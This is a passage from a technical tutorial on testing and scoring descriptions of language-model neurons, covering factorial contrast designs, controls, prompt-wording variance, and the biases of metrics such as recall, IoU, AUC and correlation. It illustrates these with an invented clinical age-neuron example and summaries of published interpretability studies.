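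An experiment with a single setting cannot separate these hypotheses. Kuo and Walker propose using two settings with different common tilts and comparing the neurons' responses to the same image in both. If the settings are too similar, the hypotheses predict nearly the same responses, but if the settings are too different, the same tilt rarely appears in both, leaving few responses to compare.

To find the best compromise, Kuo and Walker define an information gap. They imagine two decoders, programs that try to recover the likelihood or the posterior from the neurons' activity, and compute how much worse the wrong decoder should do. If the neurons encode the likelihood,

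gap = average of D(p_c(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x)) over images x and settings c,

where θ is the tilt, p_c is the correct posterior in setting c, and q is the best estimate without knowledge of the setting. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical.

Suppose an image is too faint to show whether the pattern tilts left or right. If left has a probability of 0.8 in one setting and 0.2 in the other (invented figures), the best estimate of its probability without knowing the setting is 0.5, and D is 0.19. If left has the same probability in both settings, D is zero.

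The formula also gives a gap of zero for any experiment with only one setting. Kuo and Walker checked this on 169 existing recording sessions. The two decoders' losses differed by an average of 0.0024, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.63). More recordings with only one setting would not help, just as more clinical notes would not separate age from hypertension if the two always occurred together.

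The calculation is simpler for a neuron in a language model. Suppose one reading predicts an average activation of m₁ on a text and another predicts m₂, and that activations vary around either prediction with standard deviation σ, following a normal distribution. The divergence between the two predictions is then

D = (m₁ − m₂)² / 2σ².

In this invented example, each reading predicts an activation of 3 when its concept is present and 0 when it is absent, with σ = 1. The original note about the 82-year-old gives D = 0 between the old-age and risk-factor readings, because both predict 3. A 35-year-old with hypertension gives D = 4.5. If the old-age reading predicts 1.5 for a 60-year-old, a 60-year-old with hypertension gives D = 1.1. Halving the difference between the predictions cuts the expected evidence to a quarter, so the investigator would need four such patients to match the evidence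 expected from one 35-year-old.

A text that separates one pair of readings may be useless for another. A text that mentions an 82 cm bookshelf separates the two-digit reading from the rest, but has D = 0 for old age against risk factors. Similarly, for Kuo and Walker, the settings that best expose likelihood coding differ from those that best expose posterior coding. Five readings make ten pairs, and the set of texts needs at least one informative text for each pair.

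### Eight versions of one note

The most systematic way to cover the pairs is a factorial design, which includes every combination of the factors under study. Here is a note with three of them:

"Long-standing hypertension and type 2 diabetes. Brought in by an elderly neighbour. The patient is 82."

The investigator can independently replace 82 with 35, the two illnesses with hay fever and mild eczema, and "elderly" with "friendly", which gives 8 notes. The word "elderly" describes the neighbour because an "elderly patient" of 35 would be a contradiction. The investigator measures the activation at the number, which comes last so that the activation can depend on the rest of the note.

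We now have to split the stated-age reading in two, because 35 is also a stated age. If the neuron encodes "any stated age" or "any two-digit number", it should fire on all eight notes. The table shows when it should fire under the other readings. The activations are invented.

| Stated age | Risk factors | "Elderly" | Other readings that predict firing | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | no | no | none | 0.1 |
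| 35 | yes | no | risk factors | 0.3 |
| 35 | no | yes | old people | 1.1 |
| 35 | yes | yes | risk factors, old people | 1.3 |
| 82 | no | no | stated old age, old people | 3.0 |
| 82 | yes | no | all three | 3.2 |
| 82 | no | yes | stated old age, old people | 4.0 |
| 82 | yes | yes | all three | 4.2 |

The first row already counts against "any stated age" and "any two-digit number", because the neuron is almost silent at "35". For the rest, the investigator computes the main effect of each factor: the average activation on the four notes with the factor minus the average on the four without it. For age, this is

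(3.0 + 3.2 + 4.0 + 4.2)/4 − (0.1 + 0.3 + 1.1 + 1.3)/4 = 3.6 − 0.7 = 2.9.

The same calculation gives 2.25 − 2.05 = 0.2 for risk factors and 2.65 − 1.65 = 1.0 for "elderly". The neuron therefore responds mainly to the stated old age, somewhat to the word "elderly", and hardly at all to the illnesses.

Reporting only whether the neuron fired could change the conclusion, depending on the threshold. With a threshold of 2, the neuron fires on exactly the four notes that give the age as 82, which matches "stated old age". With a threshold of 1, it fires on the six notes that mention an old person, which matches "old people". The main effects don't depend on a threshold, and they show that both factors matter, but one has about three times the effect of the other.

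The investigator should also check for interactions. Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the other. For age and risk factors, without the word "elderly", the interaction is

(3.2 − 0.3) − (3.0 − 0.1) = 0.

Every other interaction in the table is also zero, so the activation is 0.1 plus the effects of whichever factors are present. Suppose instead that the four notes without "elderly" gave 0.1 for neither factor, 0.3 for age alone, 0.3 for risk factors alone and 3.2 for both. The interaction of 2.7 would show that the neuron activates strongly only when both factors are present. Each main effect would still be 1.55, even though either factor alone raises the activation by only 0.2. The right description would then be "old patients with risk factors".

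An interaction can also come from the neuron's activation function. Suppose the weighted sum h · w_j is −2 for a plain note, old age adds 3, risk factors add 1.5, and the function sets negative values to zero. The activation is 0 for the plain note, 1 with old age alone, 0 with risk factors alone and 2.5 with both. The risk factors appear to matter only in old patients, although they add 1.5 to the weighted sum in every case. Recording the weighted sum as well as the activation reveals this constant effect.

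A third setting for the age factor, "not stated", would help test whether the neuron encodes the model's overall estimate of whether the patient is old. If it does, hypertension should raise the activation when the note gives no age, but have little effect when the note gives the age as 35. All eight notes state an age, so a small effect of risk factors in them is compatible with this account. The effect of "elderly" is harder to reconcile with it, because the word describes the neighbour, whose age is not evidence of the patient's.

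The results can also show that the design left out a relevant factor. The neuron's activation was 5.8 on the original note but no higher than 4.2 on any of the eight notes in the design. Some other difference, perhaps the mention of two falls, must account for the remaining 1.6.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a 2 × 2 design to check a published kind of claim. Other researchers had trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. But test prompts usually look like exam questions, and everyday prompts usually don't. Devbunova crossed the two factors, partly by rewriting everyday prompts as exam questions, and measured how often a probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified each kind of prompt as a test:

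| Prompts used to train the probe | Test, exam format | Test, casual | Everyday, casual | Everyday, exam format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| test in exam format, everyday in casual format | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| all four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

In the first row, the main effect of format is 97 percentage points and the main effect of the prompt's purpose is 2, so the probe had learned to detect exam questions. In the second row, the effect of format is 3 points and the effect of purpose is 96. This second result is less certain than it looks, because all the casual test prompts came from one collection of dialogues, and the probe may have learned to recognise that collection.

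### Controls that could overturn the verdict

A factorial design can only test the factors that the investigator thought of, and adding controls can change the conclusion. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) started with SAE features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, which is the usual evidence that a feature encodes reasoning. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45 and 90 percent of the features became active.

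For the remaining features, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that activated them. It also paraphrased reasoning texts so that the features no longer activated. No feature passed every test. Ma and colleagues judged each feature by the most effective of several ways of inserting tokens, which makes the first figure somewhat higher than a single method would give. Even so, the original contrast between reasoning and other text wasn't enough to identify features specific to reasoning.

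For the age neuron, each control should change one thing that the phrase "a patient's old age" commits us to. The activations in this table are again invented:

| Control text | Prediction if the neuron encodes the patient's old age | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "The dose is 82 mg." | low | 0.2 |
| "The building is 82 years old." | low | 0.4 |
| "The patient is eighty-two." | high | 2.7 |
| "Der Patient ist 82." | high | 2.9 |
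| "Born in January 1943, the patient came in during June 2025." | high | 0.3 |
| "The letter is wrong. The patient is not 82." | low | 2.8 |

The first four results support the reading. The neuron does not respond to 82 as a quantity or to the age of an object, and it responds to old age whether the text gives it in figures or words, and in German as well as English.

The birth-year result is ambiguous. The neuron may encode only ages that are stated explicitly in the text, the model may be unable to subtract 1943 from 2025, or it may do the subtraction only in a layer after the neuron's. Asking the model for the patient's age would show whether it can do the subtraction. If it answers 82, the investigator still has to find out where in the network that answer first appears.

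The last control changes the conclusion, because the neuron responds almost as strongly to a note that the patient is not 82 as to a note that the patient is 82. The neuron therefore encodes the mention of a person's old age, whether or not the text attributes that age to the patient. If a hospital monitored the neuron, notes that correct a wrong age would look the same as notes about old patients.

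The effect of "elderly" needs its own control, because the neuron may respond to that word or to the idea of old age. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) addresses the same problem with emotions. Earlier studies had found emotion representations using sentences that contained words such as "devastated". Keeman wrote 96 short scenes, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched, that convey eight emotions without naming them, and used three topics for each emotion.

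Probes on six models still separated these scenes perfectly from neutral ones. They did 1 to 7 percent worse at identifying which of the eight emotions a scene conveyed than they did on sentences with emotion words. So detecting emotion did not depend on emotion words, but identifying which emotion partly did. One person designed all the scenes. The perfect separation could also reflect some other difference between the emotional and neutral scenes, though detailed neutral stories scored low in an additional check. A comparable text for the age neuron might read "She collected her pension and steadied herself on her walking frame."

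### Using word order

Because illnesses mentioned after "82" cannot affect the activation there in a decoder-only (GPT-type) model, the investigator can remove the risk factors' influence without removing them from the note:

"Long-standing hypertension and type 2 diabetes. The patient is 82."

"The patient is 82. Long-standing hypertension and type 2 diabetes."

If the neuron responds to the illnesses, the activation at "82" should be high in the first note and low in the second. If it responds to the stated age, it should be high in both.

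Moving the sentence also changes the number's position, which may change the activation by itself. The investigator should therefore repeat the comparison with hay fever and eczema. Suppose the activation at "82" is 3.2 after hypertension and diabetes, 3.0 after hay fever and eczema, and 2.9 when either pair of illnesses comes after the age (invented figures). The change of position accounts for 0.1 of the 0.3 difference, and the risk factors account for the remaining 0.2, as in the factorial design.

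The two activations of 2.9 must be equal, apart from rounding errors, because the text up to "82" is the same. If they differ, either the program is reading the wrong token or the model, like BERT, does not process text from left to right.

Word order can also invalidate a control. If the activation is measured at "82", "An 82-year-old building" doesn't test whether the neuron distinguishes buildings from people, because the model has not yet processed "building". "The patient is 82 kg" has the same problem, since it is identical to "The patient is 82" up to and including the number. In French, the word for "years" comes after the number in "Le patient a 82 ans", so the activation at "82" may be low even if the neuron encodes age in French. The investigator can either put the clarifying words first or measure the activation at a later token.

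However, the word-order test loses its advantage at later tokens, because attention can carry information forward. The activation at the last token of a note may depend on the age, the illnesses and everything else in the note. Devbunova used the last token for this reason, to "capture the aggregated context".

### From two ages to a hundred

If the neuron's activation differs between ages 35 and 82, the neuron may encode age as a graded quantity or the category "old". To find out which, the investigator can keep the sentence fixed and vary the age from 1 to 100. The activation should rise steadily if the neuron encodes a graded quantity and jump at some age if it encodes the category.

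Suppose the activation is 0.1 at age 35 and 3.0 at age 82, as in the factorial design. A straight line between these points passes through 1.6 at 60 and 2.3 at 70. Values of 0.2 at 60 and 2.9 at 70 (invented figures) would instead indicate a category with a boundary in the sixties. If the activation peaked near 82 and fell by 95, the neuron would be responding to a particular range of ages.

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, studied how whole layers of a model, rather than single neurons, represent age. They gave Llama 3.3 70B sentences such as "He is 20 years old", with every age from 1 to 100, and recorded the activations in each layer. They then used UMAP, an algorithm that reduces long lists of numbers to points on a two-dimensional map, to plot the activations and see how the ages were arranged.

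In many layers, the ages formed a curved path. At layer 37, the path broke between 17 and 18. The break was clearest in sentences about "she", and Marinescu and colleagues report similar breaks for "he" and "someone". They suggest that the model separates teenagers from adults. If so, comparing an 82-year-old with a 12-year-old would mix old age with adulthood, so 35 would be a better age for the younger patient.

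The break is weaker evidence than it appears, because UMAP is designed to keep neighbouring points together but does not preserve distances. It can stretch a small gap or bend a straight line. Marinescu and colleagues' measure of linearity has the same weakness. They fit a straight-line relationship between age and a point's position on the map, and report how much of the variation in age it explains (R²). The average over Llama's layers is 0.98, against 0.78 for Gemma 3 27B, but these figures describe the map and may not hold for the original activations. A more direct check would be to measure the distance between the original activations for 17 and 18, and compare it with the distances from 16 to 17 and from 18 to 19, in several differently worded sentences.

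Marinescu and colleagues combine UMAP with three other methods to locate age in layers 0 to 5 of Llama. But each method uses a prompt about something different: a person's stated age, the age of legal adulthood, how long people live, or a diagnosis. A layer could matter for legal adulthood without representing a patient's age, so agreement between the methods is less informative than if they had all tested the same concept.

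In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar division between children and adults in two models that take speech as input. Before questions such as how to mend a lamp, they added a statement like "I'm six years old", using the ages 6, 7, 29 and 30. The activations for 6 and 7 stayed similar in every layer, as did those for 29 and 30, but those for 6 and 30 began to diverge at layer 7.

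This result could reflect either a category or a graded quantity, because 6 is also much closer in years to 7 than to 30. To separate the two explanations, the pairs should include 17 and 18, which are close together but on either side of the start of adulthood, and 20 and 44, which are far apart but both adult ages. The study also compared child and adult voices asking the same questions without stating an age. The models' activations for the two voices became more similar from layer 7 to layer 14, so the models' response to a stated age did not extend to an age implied only by the voice.

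The way we write numbers can produce jumps as well. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured how far apart six models' activations were for different numbers. The distances followed the ratio between the numbers, with extra gaps between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100, where the number of digits changes. Cacioli found no such gap at 15, at 150 or between cold and hot temperatures.

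The gap may arise partly because models such as Gemma and Qwen split "10" into two tokens but not "9". However, Llama 3 represents each as a single token and still showed the gap. A jump in the age neuron's activation at 10 or 100 is therefore weak evidence of a category such as "young child" or "centenarian". The number of digits does not change at 18, so the break that Marinescu and colleagues report there needs another explanation.

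As a control, the investigator can run the same numbers through a sentence about something else, such as "The dose is 20 mg", and compare the two curves. A jump that appears only for people's ages is evidence about age, while one that appears in both curves comes from the numbers. In models that split "82" into two tokens, the investigator also has to measure at the second digit, because the activation at the first digit is the same for 8, 82 and 89.

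### Too few wordings

All eight notes in the factorial design use the phrase "The patient is". If the neuron responds unusually strongly to an age after those words, the design will overestimate its response to age in general. Changing the illnesses or the neighbour doesn't help, because the phrase stays the same.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured how much prompt wording can matter. Like Devbunova, Noël studied claims that models recognise when someone is testing them. To test these claims, researchers average a model's activations on prompts that announce a test, subtract the average on prompts that suggest ordinary use, and score how well the resulting direction separates new prompts. Noël wrote six wordings for each kind of prompt and used all 36 pairings, keeping the tasks in the prompts identical.

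He then asked whether larger models had higher scores. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between score and size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wording. It was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15, so a researcher who had used only one could have reported either trend.

More test items made little difference. Noël computed a reliability coefficient, the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between models. With one wording, it was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. A study would need about nine wordings to reach the conventional standard of 0.80, but only if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. These figures come from only four models. They changed considerably in two other model families, but wording still mattered more than the choice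 of items.

The problem is probably less severe for a neuron. In Noël's experiment, the wording determined the direction itself, whereas the age neuron's weights are the same whatever the investigator writes. But the measured effect of age can still vary between wordings such as "The patient is 82", "an 82-year-old woman" and "age: 82". If the standard deviation across wordings is 0.5 (an invented figure), an investigator who uses only one wording is left with an uncertainty of about 0.5, even after testing thousands of patients. Using nine wordings reduces this to 0.5/√9, or about 0.17.

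Shared wording between notes can also make a small effect look more certain than it is. With 20 notes for each of the eight combinations and a standard deviation of 0.6 between notes, the standard error of a main effect is 0.6 × √(2/80), or about 0.09. The risk-factor effect of 0.2 would just pass a conventional significance test. But this calculation assumes that the 160 notes are independent. If they all share one wording, the true uncertainty may be several times larger, and the effect may not be real.

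### Unnatural texts and inseparable factors

Texts written for a contrast test can differ in unintended ways. A 35-year-old with several illnesses of old age is rare, so the model may assign a low probability to "35" when the illnesses come first in the text. A neuron that responds to unexpected tokens would then activate and appear to encode age or illness. Comparing the probability that the model assigns to the age in each version would reveal this difference. Using more plausible cases, such as a 35-year-old with inherited high cholesterol, would also help.

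Word counts can expose other unintended differences. In the dataset Noël examined, a classifier that used only word counts separated test prompts from everyday ones with an AUC of 0.993. An investigator can run a similar check on the notes after deleting the words that were meant to vary. If the classifier can still identify the notes about 82-year-olds, the notes differ in something besides age.

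The main effects also weight the eight notes equally, although some combinations are much rarer than others in real records. A large main effect therefore doesn't guarantee that a reading will predict the neuron's activations well. Scores on natural text measure that. Automated agents can write far more contrast tests than a person can, but they are just as likely to produce odd sentences or leave out a factor.

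Some factors cannot vary independently. Every patient who is 82 is also over 65, so a design that crosses "is 82" with "is over 65" has an empty cell for patients who are 82 but not over 65. The investigator can still test a patient of 70, who is over 65 but not 82. If the neuron responds as strongly as it does to the 82-year-old, "over 65" is the better reading. Old age and an early year of birth are also hard to separate in recent notes, but a historical text can separate them, because a man who was 35 in 1900 was not old but was born long before today's 82-year-olds.

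Some pairs of concepts cannot be separated by choosing different patients. For example, "aged 65 or over" and "at least 65 years since birth" apply to exactly the same people. If the neuron also responds equally to both phrases, the two readings describe the same behaviour, and the investigator can use whichever is clearer.

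## Scoring rival descriptions against the neuron's activations

A contrast test shows which changes to a text alter the neuron's activation, but only in texts the investigator wrote. To measure how well a description predicts the activation on ordinary notes, the investigator labels each note by whether it fits the description and whether the neuron fired on it, then computes a score from the two sets of labels. The choice of score matters because some scores are highest for the wrong description.

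### Five scores for three readings

Suppose an investigator has 1,000 clinical notes and the age neuron fires on 300 of them. For a given reading, let N_fits be the number of notes that fit it, N_active the number on which the neuron fires, and N_both the number that fit the reading and also activate the neuron. Then

recall = N_both / N_active

precision = N_both / N_fits

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

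IoU = N_both / (N_fits + N_active − N_both).

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of notes that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

Pearson correlation can use the activations themselves instead of a yes or no:

correlation = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σ_a σ_c),

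where aᵢ is the activation on note i, cᵢ is the note's label for the reading (1 or 0), ā and c̄ are the means, and σ_a and σ_c are the standard deviations.

The table uses invented figures to compare three readings of the neuron. In the correlations, a note counts as 1 if the neuron fires on it and 0 if it doesn't.

| Reading | Notes that fit | Of these, active | Recall | Precision | F1 | IoU | Correlation |
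|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| age over 65 | 320 | 280 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| risk factor | 400 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| any age stated | 900 | 300 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Recall is highest for "any age stated", although the neuron does not fire on two thirds of the notes that state an age. Broadening a description can never lower its recall, and "any text at all" always has a recall of 1. Precision tends to favor narrow descriptions. If eight notes concern 82-year-olds with diabetes and the neuron fires on all eight, the description "82-year-olds with diabetes" has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.03.

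F1, IoU and correlation all rank "age over 65" first, but F1 and IoU are not independent evidence. Oikarinen and colleagues show that F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so they always rank descriptions in the same order. Correlation adds information when it uses the actual activations, because the investigator doesn't have to choose a firing threshold, but a few very high activations can dominate it.

These definitions treat the description as a prediction of what the neuron will do. A hospital that used the neuron as an alarm for elderly patients would instead treat the neuron as the prediction and measure the share of alarms that were correct. That share is 280/300, which is recall under the definitions here but precision when the neuron is the classifier. Published papers use both conventions, so readers have to check which one applies before comparing figures.

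### The notes on which two readings disagree

The scores in the table could suggest that the risk-factor reading is about half right. Dividing the same 1,000 notes by age and risk factors gives a clearer answer:

| Notes | Number | Active | "Age over 65" predicts correctly | "Risk factor" predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| over 65, risk factor | 250 | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| over 65, no risk factor | 70 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
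| not over 65, risk factor | 150 | 20 | 130 | 20 |
| neither | 530 | 0 | 530 | 530 |

The age reading is correct on 940 notes and the risk-factor reading on 780. The whole difference of 160 comes from the 220 notes in the two middle rows, where the age reading is correct on 190 and the risk-factor reading on 30. The two readings make the same predictions on the other 780 notes.

The middle rows also show why the risk-factor reading scored as well as it did. Among patients over 65, the neuron fires on 88 percent of notes with a risk factor and 86 percent of notes without one, a difference well within sampling error. Among the other patients, it fires on only 13 percent of notes with a risk factor. Most of the 240 active notes that fit "risk factor" are therefore about patients over 65.

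An investigator who has time to read 50 notes closely should take them from the middle rows, where the readings disagree. A random 50 would include about 11 such notes. Choosing only notes on which the neuron is active is hardly better, since 220 of the 300 fit both readings. Finding the disagreements requires rough labels for every note. A program that looks for ages and names of illnesses can supply them, and the investigator can correct them by hand.

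The 20 active notes about patients who are not over 65 are worth reading separately. All 20 must state an age, because "any age stated" has a recall of 1. If most of the patients are between 60 and 65, "age over 60" may be the better description. If they are in their thirties, something about their illnesses probably activates the neuron. Either revised description needs testing on new notes, because the investigator will have chosen it to fit these.

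This comparison still uses naturally occurring notes, so old patients without risk factors may differ from other old patients in ways that neither description covers, such as which clinic wrote the note. The factorial design holds such differences constant, while this comparison shows how often each description fails in practice.

### Explain, simulate, score

Labelling 1,000 notes by hand for one neuron is feasible, but a language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the labelling and the scoring. They applied three steps to each neuron of GPT-2 XL:

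1. Explain: GPT-4 receives excerpts that activate the neuron strongly, with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. Simulate: GPT-4 receives the explanation and some excerpts without their activations, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. Score: a program computes the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

Suppose the age neuron's activations at "hypertension", "spring", "patient", "is" and "82" are 0.4, 0, 0, 0 and 5.8 (invented figures). Given the explanation "stated ages", the simulator might predict 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The correlation between the predictions and the activations is 0.998, even though 10 is far from 5.8, because correlation ignores scale. Given "illnesses", the simulator might predict 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, for a correlation of −0.18. On this excerpt, "two-digit numbers" would get the same score as "stated ages".

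According to OpenAI's summary of the same title, the method produced explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4's explanations scored lower than those written by people.

Leo Gao, one of the team, noticed early on that the explanations were too broad. He had found a neuron for "don't stop". EleutherAI, a research group, illustrates the problem with a similar feature, which activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision, and "'stop' after 'don't'" has the reverse. EleutherAI considers simulation scoring biased towards recall, which would make it score the first explanation too highly.

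The explainer's prompt can contribute to the problem. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* used puzzles with known answers, and the answer to one was historically inaccurate years. GPT-4 described these as years in historical events when given the original prompt, which would include accurate years too, but answered "incorrect historical dates" when given a revised prompt.

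### An audit of 300 high-scoring explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked whether high-scoring explanations were accurate. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, and took each as the claim that the neuron fires on all texts that fit the explanation and on no others.

To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a corpus for words on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the explanation. A manual check found more than 95 percent of the sentences valid, and they removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

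The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. This means the neurons did not fire on about a third of the sentences that fitted their explanations, and half of the words that activated them did not fit the explanations. One neuron was explained as "years, specifically four-digit years". It fired in a sentence about 1959 and in one about improving a website, but not in one about 2003.

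These explanations were far better than chance, since explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. A trained classifier that used 16 neurons with similar explanations reached 0.73, but one that used 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so most of the improvement from combining neurons had little to do with the explanations.

The correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1, so a higher score did not indicate greater accuracy among these explanations. But all 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship tends to be harder to detect over a narrow range. An explanation that scores 0.9 may still be better than one that scores 0.2.

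The two studies also tested different claims. OpenAI presented a score of 0.8 as evidence that an explanation accounts for most of a neuron's behaviour at its highest activations, but warned that even high-scoring explanations might fail on unfamiliar texts. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. A higher threshold would probably have raised recall, because strong activations tend to fit an explanation better, but it could only have lowered precision. For someone who wants to know when the neuron is active at all, the audit's figures are a better guide than the original scores.

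### Why random texts miss the counterexamples

Huang and colleagues explain how an inaccurate explanation can earn a nearly perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong. The original score used ten excerpts, of which five contained the neuron's highest activations and five were random. The top five all contain "2000", so the explanation predicts them correctly. The error shows only if one of the random five contains "2001". If p is the share of excerpts in the corpus that contain it, the probability of this is

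1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the error goes unnoticed 99.5 percent of the time. Sampling from texts that fit the explanation exposes the error, because half of the test sentences will then contain "2001" and the measured precision will be close to 0.5.

For the age neuron, the chance that a random sample exposes a wrong explanation depends on the corpus. Of the 1,000 clinical notes, 600 state an age without activating the neuron, so five random notes have a 99 percent chance of including at least one counterexample to the explanation "any age stated". If only one web excerpt in 1,000 were a counterexample, the chance for five excerpts would be 0.5 percent. The same explanation of the same neuron could then look poor on a hospital's records and excellent on web text.

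### Labels with more than one meaning

These scores are meaningful only if raters know which texts fit the label. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30 percent of the GPT-4 explanations. One of their examples, "mentions of pizza and related food items", might cover pizza toppings, all Italian food or both.

The word "specifically" causes a different problem because it is ambiguous. The explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" might mean that the neuron fires on all such punctuation, or that it fires only on periods. The neuron would fire on a question mark only under the first reading.

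The label "patients' ages, specifically ages over 65" would have the same defect. A rater who read it as "patients' ages" would mark 900 of the 1,000 notes as fitting, for an IoU of 0.33, while a rater who read it as "ages over 65" would mark 320, for an IoU of 0.82. Averaging the two scores would not measure how well either claim fits, so the investigator should split the label into two and score each one.

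Huang and colleagues suggest replacing natural language with something more exact, such as a programming language. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) takes up this idea with a structured language for describing features. A formal description such as "a number from 66 to 120 that follows 'The patient is'" leaves less to the rater's judgement, but readers have to learn the notation, and some concepts, such as frailty, are hard to express in it.

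### Two sanity checks for a metric

Even with clear labels, many metrics favour descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for this bias. Both start with a neuron whose correct concept is known, or at least well approximated, and then deliberately damage the concept's labels:

- The missing-labels test removes about half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow.
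- The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad.

A sound metric should give the damaged labels a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a metric had to detect the damage in over 90 percent of cases in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ones that matched their concept perfectly. These are some of the results for real neurons, averaged over eight sets of neurons from image and language models:

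| Metric | Missing labels detected | Extra labels detected | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

Five of the 18 metrics passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC. Cosine similarity is like correlation but does not subtract the means. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold varies.

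Here, AUC is the probability that a random active text fits the description better than a random inactive one, with ties counting half. For yes-or-no labels, it equals the average of recall and the share of inactive texts that do not fit the description. That share is close to 1 for almost any description of a rare concept, even one that makes many false predictions.

The age neuron shows how this can reverse a ranking. To the 1,000 notes, add 999,000 product listings that mention no ages or illnesses and do not activate the neuron:

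| Reading | IoU, either collection | AUC, 1,000 notes | AUC, 1,000,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| age over 65 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.967 |
| risk factor | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.900 |
| any age stated | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.9997 |

The listings move "any age stated" from last place to first, even though they contain no information about which reading is right. That description falsely predicts activation on 600 notes, which are most of the inactive notes in the small collection but a negligible share of the inactive texts in the large one. IoU does not change, because it ignores texts that neither fit the description nor activate the neuron.

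Top-and-random sampling, which Bills and colleagues used, fails for much the same reason as in the example of the year 2001. Oikarinen and colleagues tested it with 25 texts from the top 0.2 percent of activations and 25 random ones. In the collection of a million texts, the 25 random texts have only a 1.5 percent chance of including any of the 600 false predictions. The score then depends almost entirely on the top texts, so it behaves like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that reliance on top activations also contributed to the BERT illusion.

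The failures were also clear in language models. For neurons in GPT-2 XL's output layer, correlation over all the tokens detected the extra labels every time, while AUC and correlation on a top-and-random sample detected them about half the time.

PRISM's AUC works in the opposite direction, measuring whether texts written for the label have higher activations than unrelated texts. This version detected extra labels almost every time but missing labels only 53 percent of the time, so a label that is too narrow may score as well as the right one. Scores based on generated texts often share this bias, because the "unrelated" texts may also contain the concept. Huang and colleagues used generated texts only for precision and measured recall on corpus texts.

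A good metric must pass both tests, but passing them is not enough. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also checked how well each metric picked out the correct concept from a list of candidates, mostly for output neurons whose role is known. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, F1 and IoU 0.81, recall 0.67, and correlation on a top-and-random sample 0.66. Cosine similarity scored 0.87, but its performance fell almost to zero when they added 1 to every activation in one model, a shift that need not affect what the model computes. Neurons in the middle of a network may behave differently from output neurons, so the exact order of the better metrics is uncertain.

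### Measuring correlation with fewer labels

Recall became popular partly because it is cheap, since raters only look at inputs that activate the neuron. Correlation needs labels for the whole dataset. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this labelling would cost about $600 for a single description of one neuron in an image model.

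They solve this with importance sampling. They show raters mainly the inputs likely to affect the correlation, then weight each input to correct for how likely it was to be chosen. The weight is p/q, where p is the input's probability under uniform sampling and q is its probability in the actual sample.

Skipping the correction can greatly inflate the precision estimate. Suppose an investigator labels 60 of the 300 active notes and 40 of the 700 inactive ones. About 60 of the sampled active notes and 34 of the sampled inactive ones will fit "any age stated", so the uncorrected precision is 60/94, or 0.64. But each sampled active note represents 5 notes and each sampled inactive one represents 17.5. The corrected estimate is 300/(300 + 595), or 0.34, close to the true value of 0.33.

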